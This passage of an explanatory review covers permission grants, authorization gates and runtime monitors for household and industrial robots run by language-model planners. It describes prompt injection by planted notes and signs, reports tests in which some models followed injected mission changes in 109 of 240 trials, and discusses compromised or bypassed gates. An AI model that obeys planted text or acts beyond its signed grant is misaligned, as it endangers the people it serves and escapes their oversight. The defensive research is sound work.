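3. the hardware it needs
4. the permissions it requests
5. how it handles failure
6. its version

The sample declaration is for a navigation skill. The skill needs a laser distance sensor, a motion sensor and sole control of the wheels. It requests permission to move but not to enter restricted zones. If it fails, it retries once, and its safe stop is to brake and hold still.

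Before installing a skill, the robot checks its declaration and rejects the skill if the household's policy forbids a requested permission, required hardware is missing, or the declaration is incomplete. An update that requests a new permission needs a new approval, even if the skill's inputs and outputs stay the same. The declaration sets the most the skill may do in any task, and a grant for a particular task can allow less. For example, the household might install a grasping skill that can lift any object up to two kilograms, but let it lift only groceries during a delivery.

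Qin and colleagues tested whether such declarations would have predicted faults that other developers had already documented in real robot software. They reconstructed the declarations from each program's public interface and fixed the checking rules beforehand, so they could not adjust the rules to fit the known faults. A prediction counted only if it also identified the right kind of cause. The check predicted 10 of 32 faults in one collection and 10 of 16 in another, while the strongest conventional check predicted two and three, respectively.

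In one typical fault, two programs steered the same wheels. In a simulation, the robot moved 0.37 to 0.77 metres in four seconds under one program, but no more than 0.08 metres when both sent commands.

The check raised no false alarms on 16 corrected versions of the faults. This was a fairly easy test, because the researchers made each correction by removing the exact mismatch the check detects. On six repairs by the original developers, it raised one false alarm.

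None of the predicted faults involved permissions, and neither collection contained a documented permission fault, so Qin and colleagues call the permission part "forward-looking". Their results are decent evidence that declarations can catch incompatible skills, but don't yet show that declared permissions prevent harm. The prototype also relies on developers to fill in the declarations truthfully. A skill that does more than its declared permissions allow would pass the installation check, so the robot still has to check its actions while it runs.

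### The grocery errand as a written grant

The example household's errand is a standing instruction, but it doesn't need standing rights. The adults can approve a template once. Each time one of them orders groceries, the system fills in a new grant from the template and shows it on that adult's phone, and the adult confirms it along with the order. For a Tuesday delivery, the grant might look like this:

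| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Issuer | The adult who placed the order |
| Holder | The household assistant, using this robot only |
| Task | Take in Tuesday's order, put it away and replace missing items |
| Looking | The doorstep, hall and kitchen; delete pictures within a day |
| Front door | One opening, then closing and locking |
| Carrying | Groceries from this order, from the doorstep to the kitchen; no medicines, sharp objects or anything with a camera |
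| Cupboards and appliances | Refrigerator, freezer and pantry |
| Spending | Up to $30 with fees, at the usual supermarket, only for ordered items that did not arrive; no gift cards or subscriptions |
| Sending out | Messages to the two adults and the replacement order; no video to the maker |
| Conditions | See a delivery on the doorstep camera before opening the door; compare every bag with the order before buying |
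| Sources for details | The shop's order record for items and its delivery notice for the time; no notes, labels or spoken remarks |
| Passing on | Only the spending right, only to the shopping agent, which may not pass it further |
| Start and end | From the notice that the driver is on the way, but not before 8 a.m., until the food is away and the door is locked, or 8 p.m. at the latest |
| Version | 1 |

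The assistant may do only what the grant lists, so if its planner runs in the cloud, the grant would need another entry for the images or object descriptions sent to the planner.

The field for sources provides much of the protection against planted text. A note on a bag can't add an item to the replacement order, because only the shop's record can do that. The field follows a distinction in AGAC between *data*, which may inform the assistant, and *evidence*, which may also settle a choice that the grant has left open, such as the delivery time. Each source gets its role in advance, and no message can change it.

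The grant also reveals problems while an adult can still solve them. Suppose Tuesday's order includes a packet of paracetamol. The robot isn't allowed to carry medicines, but leaving the packet on the doorstep would be unsafe. The order lists its contents, so the phone can display a prompt about the packet when the adult places the order. The adult can then permit the robot to put it in one high cupboard, or arrange to collect it in person.

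When **the grant ends** at 8 p.m., the robot may be standing at the open door with a jar in its hand. It should keep the rights to put the jar down and to close and lock the door until it has done both. If an adult changes the grant at 3 p.m., the change creates version 2, and the assistant may not start any new actions under version 1. Wei and Xiong point out that withdrawing a right can stop new actions and help to cancel pending ones, but can't recall information that has already been sent.

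When grants overlap, withdrawing one can leave the robot with access through another. If the robot also has permission to open every kitchen cupboard for a week of cleaning, removing the pantry from the grocery grant doesn't keep the robot out of the pantry. *AC4A* (2026), a permission system for agents that use apps and websites, has this weakness because it allows overlapping permissions, and the user has to notice that deleting one leaves the other in force. After each withdrawal, a household's app should list what the robot can still open.

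### Who fills in the fields

Few parents would write a 14-row table before every delivery. The remaining options are to use defaults, ask the person each time, or have a model draft or predict the answers.

Defaults suit the parts of an errand that rarely change, such as the route from the door to the kitchen. The main danger is turning one decision into a permanent rule. Yan describes a system called Janus that does this, and reports that in tests with simulated users, a rule that fitted one case sometimes did not fit a later one. An adult who lets the robot into the pantry on Tuesday may not want it there the night before a birthday, when presents are hidden on the top shelf.

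In *AC4A*, the user writes a request in ordinary language, such as access to July's calendar, and a language model turns it into a formal permission for the user to review. The system can also infer permissions from the agent's plan. This is convenient, but if the plan involves more access than the task needs, the draft permission will too. If a robot's plan includes streaming video to a remote operator, for example, the draft will include the right to do so, and a parent in a hurry may not realise that another plan would have worked without the stream.

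Prompts let a person decide on each action, but they add up quickly. Suppose the assistant asks before it looks at the doorstep, opens the door, carries each of five bags, opens each of three storage places and places the replacement order. That makes 11 prompts per delivery, or 1,144 a year with two deliveries a week. Approving one grant per order would take 104 prompts a year.

Wei and Xiong treat *prompt fatigue*, the tendency to approve requests without reading them, as a security vulnerability. They want developers to report the number of approvals per completed task alongside the success rate. They also argue that an approval doesn't count if the person couldn't understand the request, and cite phone permissions, which people already understood poorly in 2012. Yan's prompts described each action without recommending an answer, and people still approved many actions that nobody had asked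 for. Making the "Allow" button larger than the others would probably lead people to approve even more of them.

### Predicting what a person would allow

Prediction could shorten the list of questions. Cui and colleagues propose a model for this called PATH (Parent-gated Authorization Transformer for Hierarchies). A transformer is the type of neural network used in language models.

PATH arranges permissions as parents and children. A child permission makes sense only if the user also grants its parents. In one of the researchers' examples, placing an order requires permission both to add items to the basket and to use the credit card. The model calculates

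*P(child) = P(child if the user grants all parents) × P(first parent) × P(second parent)*

Suppose PATH estimates a 90% chance that an adult would let the assistant fill the basket, a 60% chance that the adult would let it use the card, and an 80% chance that an adult who granted both would also permit the order. The overall chance that the adult would permit the order is then 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.6, or about 43%. With a cutoff of 50%, PATH predicts that the adult would not permit it.

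Under this rule, a child can never be more likely than its parents, so PATH can't predict that someone will allow the order but refuse the card. The rule multiplies the parents' probabilities as if they were independent, but someone who trusts an assistant with the basket is probably more likely to trust it with the card. The formula therefore tends to underestimate consent, which is safer than overestimating it, though training may partly correct the error.

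The rule makes predictions consistent without narrowing permissions. An adult who allows one order also allows use of the card, which could pay for other things. Under least privilege, the card permission would apply only to that order.

The test on real users used a public dataset of 201 people's answers about sharing data with AI agents. It covered 65 scenarios and 447 permissions, but about 78% of the possible answers were missing because each person saw only some of the questions. Cui and colleagues trained PATH on 150 of these people and 500 fictional participants generated by ChatGPT, then tested it on the other 51. Only "Yes, always share" counted as consent, so "Yes, but ask me first" counted as no, which is the right choice for a system that might act without asking.

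PATH made no inconsistent predictions, whereas a simple model that judged each permission separately made them in 11% of cases. PATH's accuracy was modest. Its AUC was 0.677, which means it ranks a permission the person granted above one they didn't about two times in three, compared with half the time for guessing. The best rival model's AUC was 0.678. PATH's F1 score was 0.406, the highest in the test. F1 combines the share of predicted consents that are correct with the share of real consents that the model finds. If the two shares were equal, about six in ten of PATH's predicted consents would be wrong.

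That may be good enough to decide which questions to show first, but not to skip them. The answers were also about sharing data, and nobody has shown that they predict whether the same person would let a robot open a door.

### How much control people want over chores

Yang, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *Preserving Sense of Agency*, asked 21 people about physical tasks at home. Participants watched a video of a mobile robot with an arm and compared four versions of it: one that was fully autonomous, one that learned from the user's demonstrations, one operated by a remote professional, and one operated by the user. They rated how much in control each version would make them feel, then ranked the four for several tasks.

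Most people preferred a fully autonomous robot for watering plants and fetching the mail. Among those who described these tasks as low-risk, over 90% chose as their first choice either the autonomous robot or one they had taught. For preparing a snack for a child with allergies or fetching medication after surgery, people mostly ranked the robot they steered themselves first and the fully autonomous one last. Preferences for feeding the dog and playing a board game with an ill mother fell in between. Some people wanted a human to control the robot for these tasks, even a stranger, while those who distrusted remote operators preferred a robot they had taught.

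Fetching the mail is fairly close to bringing in groceries, so the answers somewhat support letting the robot do that part alone. But more than a third of participants raised security or trust concerns about the plant and mail tasks. One didn't want a stranger to see their packages and possibly their address.

On a five-point scale, the researchers' statistical model predicts a sense of control of 3.4 for a robot the user steers, 2.5 for one the user teaches and 1.5 for a fully autonomous one. For a robot controlled by a remote operator, it predicts about 1.4, or 2.6 if the user trusts the operator. The result for the taught robot is the most useful for designing grants, because people may feel reasonably in control of a robot that acts alone if they have set its instructions. A grant that an adult writes or edits might have the same effect, although the study didn't test written limits.

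The 21 participants were all between 18 and 34, 18 were women, and none used the robot. They stated their preferences, which aren't always the safest choices. Some doubted they could steer a robot well, and an adult steering one by phone from a train could easily have it pick up the wrong snack.

### When to ask and when to guess

A rough calculation shows why an assistant should treat the pantry and the front door differently. Let *p* be the chance that the adult would consent, *h* the harm if the assistant acts without consent, and *a* the cost of one interruption. If people answered every prompt carefully, the assistant should ask whenever

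*(1 − p) × h > a*

When *p* is 95%, asking is worthwhile if a wrong guess would do more than 20 times as much harm as an interruption. Putting rice on the wrong shelf probably does less harm than that, and letting in a stranger does far more. If the assistant guessed about all 104 door openings in a year and was right 95% of the time, it would open the door against the family's wishes about five times.

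Tired people don't answer carefully, though. If they approve 40% of the requests they should refuse, as in Yan's test, each prompt prevents only 60% of the harm it could have. A prompt is then worthwhile only if the harm would be worse than about 33 interruptions. The assistant should still ask about the door, but the household should remove prompts about rice and cupboards so that adults still read the few that remain.

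Wei and Xiong require fresh human approval for physical actions, disclosures and irreversible spending. Standing rights may cover reading information and making reversible changes. Taken literally, this could require a prompt for every jar the robot moves, which would bring the fatigue back. It is more workable to treat moving a jar as reversible and opening the front door as irreversible. The adult who confirms Tuesday's grant with the order gives fresh approval for one door opening while already thinking about the delivery.

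In the example household, the assistant could use defaults for looking around the kitchen and carrying ordinary groceries. It could predict which cupboard the family would choose for a new kind of food, because an adult can easily move the food later. An adult should explicitly set the limits on the door and the money, and the assistant should not be able to raise them based on a prediction. No grant allows the assistant to change logs or safeguards.

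Some permission requests will still come up in the middle of an errand. If the freezer is full, the robot may need to open the second freezer in the garage, which the grant doesn't cover. The assistant should ask once, name the garage door and the freezer, and offer a narrower option, such as leaving the food in an insulated bag in the kitchen. If neither adult replies, the assistant should treat the silence as a refusal and use the bag.

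## Checking each action before the robot moves

The adults in the example household have confirmed Tuesday's grant for the grocery delivery. Before the robot moves, a program called the *authorization gate* compares each action the planner proposes with that grant, and passes the action to the machinery only if the grant covers it. A separate *safety gate* checks whether the action could hurt somebody or break something, whoever asked for it.

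Both gates belong outside the planner because planted text can mislead it. *AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026) points out that if the same language model plans and judges, anyone who misleads the planner also misleads the judge. The planner's confidence is no protection either. *Silent Failures in Physical AI* (Or, 2026), a review of runtime authorization by the head of the company STATE16, notes that a robot may confidently choose a path from an incorrect map.

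### Safe and authorized are different questions

In Chepuri and Srivastava's main example, a hospital robot must carry a package of medicine to Nurse Station 101. On the way, its camera reads a printed notice saying that Station 101 is closed and that packages should go to Station 103. The planner treats the notice as a change of plan, and the robot drives to Station 103 without hitting anything or breaking a speed limit. A safety check finds nothing wrong, but nobody with authority approved the new destination. Even if the notice is true, the robot should wait for the operator to sign a new destination.

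An authorized action can still be unsafe. The household robot has permission to carry bags to the kitchen throughout the delivery, but doing so is unsafe while the 8-year-old is running across the hall in front of it.

Heydari Shahna, Park and colleagues (2026) compared several designs on a simulated excavator in *From LLM Plans to Authorized Motion*. They ran 32 transfers with an empty bucket under each design and deliberately made some of the proposals unauthorized or dangerous. With only a physical check, the machine reached an unauthorized target eight times. With only a check of the operator's rules, it reached no unauthorized targets but broke speed limits or entered the zone kept clear for workers 16 times. With both checks, it had no failures of either kind and reached all 32 authorized goals.

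### How AuthGuard-R checks an action

AuthGuard-R, published in September 2026, is the most complete design for an authorization gate on a robot. It starts with a *signed mission*, which does the same job as the household's grant. A program turns the operator's request into fixed fields: the robot, the allowed actions, objects and regions, numerical limits, conditions, an expiry time and a unique number. A language model may draft these fields, but the operator has to confirm them and then sign them digitally, as an adult signs a payment mandate. A request like "Bring the package to the office" can't be signed until it is clear which package and which office the operator means. The system keeps the original request to explain the mission to people, but only the fields control the robot.

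A program called the normalizer translates the planner's output, which may be a command or a piece of code, into a standard form. The form gives the type of action, the object, the starting point and destination, the tool, and numbers such as speed and force. If a protected field is missing or ambiguous, the system rejects the action or asks for clarification. The normalizer may not guess, for example by substituting the nearest container when the system can't identify the one the planner named.

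The gate applies this rule to the result:

*Auth(M, a, s, t) = 1 if and only if a ∈ Π(M, s, t)*

Here *M* is the signed mission, *a* is the proposed action, *s* is the current state of the robot and its surroundings, and *t* is the time. *Π(M, s, t)* is the set of actions the mission permits in that state at that time, and ∈ means "belongs to". The result is 1 if the action is authorized and 0 if it is not. The gate authorizes an action only if the signed mission permits it under the present conditions. For example, if the mission allows the robot to open a door once, that action stays in the set until the robot has opened the door.

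In practice, the gate makes a series of separate checks, *C*, and joins them with "and" (∧):

*Auth(M, a, s, t) = C₁ ∧ C₂ ∧ … ∧ Cₘ*

One failed check is enough for a refusal. The main checks are whether:

- the mission names this robot
- the mission is active and has not expired
- the mission allows this type of action and this tool
- the object and the places are on the signed lists
- numbers such as force and duration are within their limits
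- the mission's conditions hold, such as a low battery for a return to base
- every protected detail came from an acceptable source

Checking the robot's identity prevents somebody from presenting a valid mission to a different machine. This matters because two robots may accept the same command to move an object even though one is much stronger.

The source check uses labels that record where each piece of information entered the system, such as the operator, a trusted sensor, the camera, the microphone, a retrieved document or the model itself. The labels don't show whether the information is true. Each field has its own list of acceptable sources. A trusted sensor may update the robot's position, but only the operator or a supervisor may change the destination, the object or the permission to record. Labelling each piece works better than giving the planner's whole input one trust score,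 because that input can mix the signed task, a stranger's notice and the model's own guesses.

Riskier actions need more approvals. The system calculates a risk score from the type of action, the place, the object, the force, the effect on privacy and the current state. An action needs one approval if its score is below a first threshold, two if it is between the first and second thresholds, and approval from a set number of people in a larger group if it is above the second. For example, an operator alone can send the robot along a public corridor, but entering a restricted area also requires a supervisor's approval, and disabling a safety interlock requires the group's. Each approval should cover one action under one version of the mission, so approval to enter one restricted room does not cover the next. The planner can't lower the score by describing an action more mildly, because the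 system scores a standard form of the action rather than the planner's description.

The safety gate makes its own decision, and the motor controller acts only if both gates agree:

*execute = authorized ∧ safe*

Chepuri and Srivastava put the authorization gate first so that the robot doesn't waste time on safety calculations for an action it isn't allowed to take. The reverse order would be equally secure.

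Finally, the system records every decision in a tamper-evident log. Each entry contains a *hash*, a short code calculated from the new entry and the previous entry's hash. If someone alters an entry, every later hash stops matching. An intruder could still delete the log and write a new one, so the system regularly signs the latest hash or stores it with a separate trusted service. For a high-risk robot, it might do this after every sensitive action. The log also needs encryption, because the hashes don't keep it private and a household's log would show when people come and go.

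### What the tests of AuthGuard-R found

Chepuri and Srivastava first wrote 11 unauthorized but physically harmless actions and seven legitimate ones. With only a safety gate, all 11 unauthorized actions went through, because the researchers had chosen actions that would pass it. Using both gates blocked all 11 and still let all seven legitimate actions through.

The researchers then tested two language models as planners. In 240 trials, untrusted text or speech contained instructions to change the signed mission. The planners followed these instructions in 109 trials, and the gate rejected all 109 of the resulting actions. Claude Haiku 4.5 followed 23 of 120 attempts, while Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model, followed 86 of 120. When the attacks used fixed wording, Haiku accepted a substitute object in all ten attempts but followed only one of the other 50. In 40 attempts, neither model used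 a capability that the mission had not granted.

The planners' results are more informative than the gate's perfect score. The gate is ordinary code that compares an action with a list, so the 109 rejections mainly confirm that the code works when the mission and the standard form are correct. The researchers left simulator and full robot tests to future work, so nobody yet knows how well the normalizer would work in a real kitchen. Seven legitimate actions are far too few to estimate how often the gate would wrongly block one. Both planners are small by current standards, and stronger ones might follow fewer of these changes.

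An accident during the tests showed that a gate can enforce the written mission correctly and still allow an unintended action. A planner proposed returning to base, and the gate allowed it because the mission left out the intended condition that the battery had to be low. After the researchers added the condition, the gate rejected the same action.

### Checking again during the movement

Permission for a long movement can end before the movement does. Heydari Shahna and colleagues designed a system called execution-bound authorization for this problem. They simulated a 30-tonne excavator that carries out work orders from a language model. After an order passes the checks, the system issues a *lease*, a single-use permit for the exact motion the software has generated. The lease doesn't cover any other motion, even one the operator's rules would allow.

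Just before the robot moves, the system rechecks the lease, the current rules and the joint positions. It tolerates a little drift, because a loaded robot never stays completely still. A version that required an exact match rejected 24 of 120 legitimate requests because the robot had drifted four millimetres. The system also locks the permission list during this check. If the operator withdraws a permission, the withdrawal takes effect either before the check, which then fails, or after the robot starts moving, when a monitor detects it.

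In 552 attack cases, the full design started no unauthorized movements. It also allowed all 120 legitimate requests. Another version made every check at approval, but just before movement it checked only that the lease was genuine, current and unused. It started 120 unauthorized movements. This version relied on the results of earlier checks, which Saltzer and Schroeder warned against.

During movement, the monitor checks every 10 milliseconds that the permission still holds and that the joints are following the plan. The researchers tested it by closing the dumping site while the excavator was carrying a load there. The machine left no soil on the closed site if it had not yet begun to dump, and at most 0.33 cubic metres if it had, compared with 1.23 under a gate that checked only at the start. Some of that soil was already in the air when the monitor reacted. The machine then needed a new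 lease to continue.

All of this took place in simulation, and the simulator paused the excavator while the software calculated how to stop. That calculation typically took 142 milliseconds, and a real excavator would keep moving during that time.

In a home, the scene will probably change more often than the robot's permissions. *Harnessing Embodied Agents*, by Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), two of whom also worked on ECM Contracts, describes a *runtime governance layer* that accounts for both. The layer first checks whether the robot has the skill the action requires and may use it in that setting. It then allows the action, refuses it, refers it to a person or modifies it, for example by lowering the speed and grip force when people are in the room. One program monitors the movement, and a recovery program decides whether to retry, return to a safe state or ask for help. People can intervene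 throughout, and the layer keeps a log.

The option to modify an action would be useful in the example household. If the planner proposes carrying the eggs too fast, the governance layer can slow the robot down, whereas AuthGuard-R can only reject the action and leave the planner to try again.

In 1,000 simulated trials, the layer blocked 96.2% of unauthorized actions before they began. The researchers' own versions of two earlier filters did equally well, but detected none of the violations that arose during a movement, while the layer detected 61.3%. The layer detected only 24.8% of cases where a person came too close, because the watcher responds to people only in the setting for spaces shared with humans, so a home robot should always use that setting.

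The 61.3% result largely reflects the researchers' assumption about how often the simulated watcher would notice a violation, not the performance of any real sensor. They set the chance of noticing each violation between 30% and 90% depending on the setting, with an average of 60%. When they raised it to 100%, the watcher detected 96.4% of violations, but they didn't count the false alarms that a more sensitive watcher would cause in practice. Frequent false alarms would soon annoy a family enough to lower the watcher's sensitivity.

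These checks should be fast enough for a home robot. The governance layer's checks before each action took less than a millionth of a second in simulation, and the excavator's typically took half a millisecond. Qin and colleagues estimate that a real robot would need another 0.1 to 0.5 milliseconds for each message between programs. These delays would barely affect a planner that takes several seconds to decide.

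### Permissions for the robot's own programs

Many robots use ROS 2, free software that lets their programs exchange messages over named channels. For example, one program might publish camera images on a channel that another reads. *ROS 2 Access Control Policies* (White and Fazzari, 2019) describes a file that limits these exchanges. For each program, the file lists the channels it may publish on or read, the services it may request or provide, and the longer tasks it may start or carry out. ROS 2 refuses anything the file doesn't allow, and a rule that denies access overrides one that grants it. According to the ROS 2 security documentation, a central authority signs the permissions, and the other programs check the signature before they grant access.

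The ROS 2 tutorial *Setting access controls* gives an example in which a program may publish only on a channel called "chatter" and a few others it needs for housekeeping. If somebody redirects the program to another channel, it won't start as long as the robot's security mode is set to "enforce". The sample permissions last ten years, which suits a permanent part of the robot but is too long for a single delivery.

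Such a file could stop the household's shopping program from sending commands to the arm, but it couldn't allow trips to the kitchen while blocking trips to a bedroom, because both commands would normally use the same channel. White and Fazzari also advise caution with wildcards, which grant access to every channel whose name fits a pattern. Because of how ROS 2 translates names, a pattern meant for some channels can also grant access to tasks with similar names.

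Writing these files by hand is tedious. *SROS2* (2022) presents tools that translate permissions from familiar ROS 2 terms into the low-level form and can work out the permissions a running robot requires. But a list based on what programs currently do will include any access they use unnecessarily.

The files are most useful for protecting the gates. When only the program behind both gates may publish commands to the motors, the planner can't bypass the gates. Chepuri and Srivastava recommend a similar arrangement, and warn that the motor controller must never fall back on the planner's raw commands if the gate crashes.

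### When the sensors are blocked

A gate can apply every rule correctly and still make a dangerous decision if the robot is wrong about its surroundings. Or gives the example of a warehouse robot that wants to drive down an aisle at 1.2 metres per second. It takes 0.25 seconds to react, brakes at 1.6 metres per second squared and keeps a margin of 0.2 metres. The distance it needs is

*speed × reaction time + speed² ÷ (2 × braking) + margin = 0.30 + 0.45 + 0.20 = 0.95 metres*

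Something blocks the sensors' view, so the robot can be sure of only 0.8 metres of clear floor. The rest of the aisle may be empty, but the robot has too little evidence to drive at the proposed speed. An ordinary check of the instruction would miss this, because "move to the target pallet" is a harmless request. The motor controller could miss it too if it relies on an old map. This is what Or calls a *silent failure*, in which the system keeps running normally while acting on false information about its surroundings.

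Or's review describes five possible decisions: authorize the action, modify it, block it, switch to a fallback such as a safe stop, or refer it to a person. Modifying the action would solve the warehouse problem, because at 1 metre per second the robot needs about 0.76 metres to stop, less than the 0.8 metres it can see.

There is no such compromise for the household's front door. If the courier leans a parcel against the doorstep camera, the robot can't see the delivery, which its grant requires before it opens the door. The gate should keep the door shut, even though a delivery is the most likely reason for the blocked view, and the assistant should message the adults.

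### Five proposed actions

At 3 p.m. on Tuesday, the notice that the driver is on the way has arrived, the doorstep camera is working, and the robot is waiting in the hall. The gates would treat five proposals from the planner as follows:

| Proposed action | Authorization gate | Reason | Safety gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the front door to the courier | Allows it | The camera shows a delivery, the time is right and the robot has not used its one opening | Allows it once nobody is in the door's path |
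| Unlock the back door | Refuses | The grant covers only the front door | Would allow it |
| Record the hallway | Refuses | The grant covers looking and pictures, not video or sound | Would allow it |
| Pay $34 | Refuses | The limit is $30, including fees | Has nothing to check |
| Take the parcel next door, as a note on it asks | Refuses | The grant covers carrying only to the kitchen, and a note can't change that | Would allow it if the path is clear |

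The safety gate alone would have stopped none of the four unauthorized actions.

**The front door.** The gate checks only that the camera program has detected a delivery at an expected time, so anybody carrying a cardboard box might pass as a courier. The household could add a condition, such as a code from the shop that the courier enters on the keypad. The camera program's detections and any text in the same image need different labels, because the program counts as a trusted sensor that can satisfy a condition of the grant, while the text can't change the grant.

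Unlocking the back door might help if the courier has walked around the house. But the 8-year-old may be playing in the garden, or the adults may have left that door out of the grant because it has no camera. The gate doesn't need the reason to refuse the action. The assistant can message an adult, who can approve a new version of the grant or ask the courier to return to the front. The refusal has to prevent the robot from unlocking the door by hand as well as electronically.

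**The recording** reveals an ambiguity in the grant's "looking" entry, which requires the robot to delete pictures within a day. A planner could treat a video as a series of pictures. AuthGuard-R would treat recording as a separate action that needs its own permission. Even so, the adults should change the template to say "still pictures", because a later program may apply it less strictly. Refusing the recording doesn't stop the robot from steering by camera.

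AuthGuard-R's extra approvals wouldn't help with the $34 order, because the gate checks them only after an action has passed the mission's own limits. An adult would have to approve a new version of the grant with a higher limit, or the assistant could leave out enough items to bring the total down to $30. Splitting the order in two shouldn't work, since the household's ledger counts both parts against the same limit.

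The gate checks only the action that the planner proposes after reading the note on the parcel, not the note itself. The robot could still obey a harmless note, such as "this way up". If one of the adults did write the note about the neighbour, that adult can confirm it on a phone.

### Where the checks can fail

A gate enforces a grant even when the grant is wrong. If the template said "outside doors" instead of "front door", the gate would let the robot unlock the back door for the courier. Chepuri and Srivastava accept this limit. They prove that the gate enforces what the operator signed, but they don't prove that the signed permissions are sensible. They want the confirmation screen to highlight any permission that creates a privacy or physical risk. That should help with an obvious mistake, but it wouldn't have revealed the missing battery condition, because the screen can highlight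 only what is in the grant. Qin and colleagues suggest having experts write the rules, test them in simulation and revise them after reading the logs. A family can't do all of that, so the maker would have to supply well-tested templates.

**Mistaken identity** can make a correct rule fail. If a neighbour's shopping is on the same doorstep and the robot identifies it as the family's, the gate will allow the move because both the object and the destination appear to be approved. Chepuri and Srivastava describe a similar error with locations, in which a robot in Room 103 identifies its location as Room 101. They recommend independent testing, combining several sensors and setting low-level safety limits. In the example household, the robot could weigh each bag when lifting it. If the shop's record adds up to six kilograms and the bags weigh two, the robot should put them back and ask. Weighing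 won't distinguish between two bottles of similar size, so the ban on carrying medicines still depends partly on the cameras.

If an intruder takes over the gate, its guarantees no longer hold. Chepuri and Srivastava acknowledge this and propose keeping the gate small and simple enough for outsiders to review, and perhaps running it on separate hardware. Their list of components that must be trustworthy has nine entries, including the clock, the key store, the program that writes missions and the one that estimates the robot's position. The log offers limited help, because a compromised gate can write false entries and the hashes reveal only changes made after an entry is written.

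The gate can also be weakened without an attack. It keeps a record of used missions, so if a technician restores the robot from last week's backup, a mission used since then could become valid again until it expires. Chepuri and Srivastava suggest a counter that can only go up, or a copy of the record stored elsewhere. The household should also keep some limits that don't depend on the gate. For example, the bank's weekly cap on the card would stop an intruder who controlled the robot from emptying the account, though the intruder could still open the door.

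**Allowed actions can be harmful in combination.** AuthGuard-R counts a sequence as authorized if every action in it is authorized. The grocery grant lets the robot open the front door and put food away in the kitchen. If the robot opens the door, carries the first bag inside and starts filling the refrigerator without closing the door, it has stayed within the grant but left the house open.

Designers partly address this by making permissions depend on what has already happened. In AuthGuard-R, an action allowed before a delivery can be forbidden after it. The excavator system also checks the order of actions and any total limits. The household could add a condition that the robot may not leave the hall while the front door is open. The robot would then bring all the bags into the hall and lock the door before going to the kitchen. These conditions work for combinations that somebody has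 foreseen. For the rest, the family has to rely on the watcher, the log and their own observation.

A long wait can also be harmful. A series of false warnings could keep the robot in the hall until the frozen food melts, even if the robot never takes an unauthorized action. Chepuri and Srivastava include this kind of delay in their list of attacks, but they didn't test it on the two planners. A gate can't force a robot to act, so a simple precaution is to alert the adults if the errand takes more than half an hour.

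**Stopping can be dangerous too.** Heydari Shahna and colleagues compared two ways of stopping the excavator as it swung a full bucket. When the software froze the target position, the swing motor reached its limit, and the machine swung back by up to 24.9 degrees and took up to 6.3 seconds to settle. With a planned stop, it swung back by at most 0.05 degrees and settled within 2.1 seconds.

The planned stop also had drawbacks. The machine travelled up to 33 degrees further before it came to rest, and the checks on the stopping motion covered the joints, hydraulics and acceleration, but not whether anybody was standing in the way. The best way to stop depends on what the machine is doing, because freezing spilled slightly less soil on the closed site when the closure came during dumping (at most 0.24 cubic metres, compared with 0.33 for the planned stop).

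Freezing can be dangerous at home too. If the robot loses its permission while lifting a six-kilogram bag past the 8-year-old, it would leave the bag hanging over the child's head. Chepuri and Srivastava would approve a few emergency actions in advance, such as stopping, releasing a dangerous grip, returning to a marked safe position and calling for help. Each would be allowed only under narrow conditions, so that an attacker couldn't fake an emergency to move the robot around. The household robot already keeps the right to put down what it is holding, and that right should include moving the load away from people first.

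Qin and colleagues' design halts everything if the governance layer crashes, though they concede that this may cause failures when time is short. They would leave the fastest reactions, such as reflexes that avoid a collision, to the motor controller rather than route them through the governance layer. The household robot should likewise be able to pull its arm back from a child's hand without waiting for either gate.
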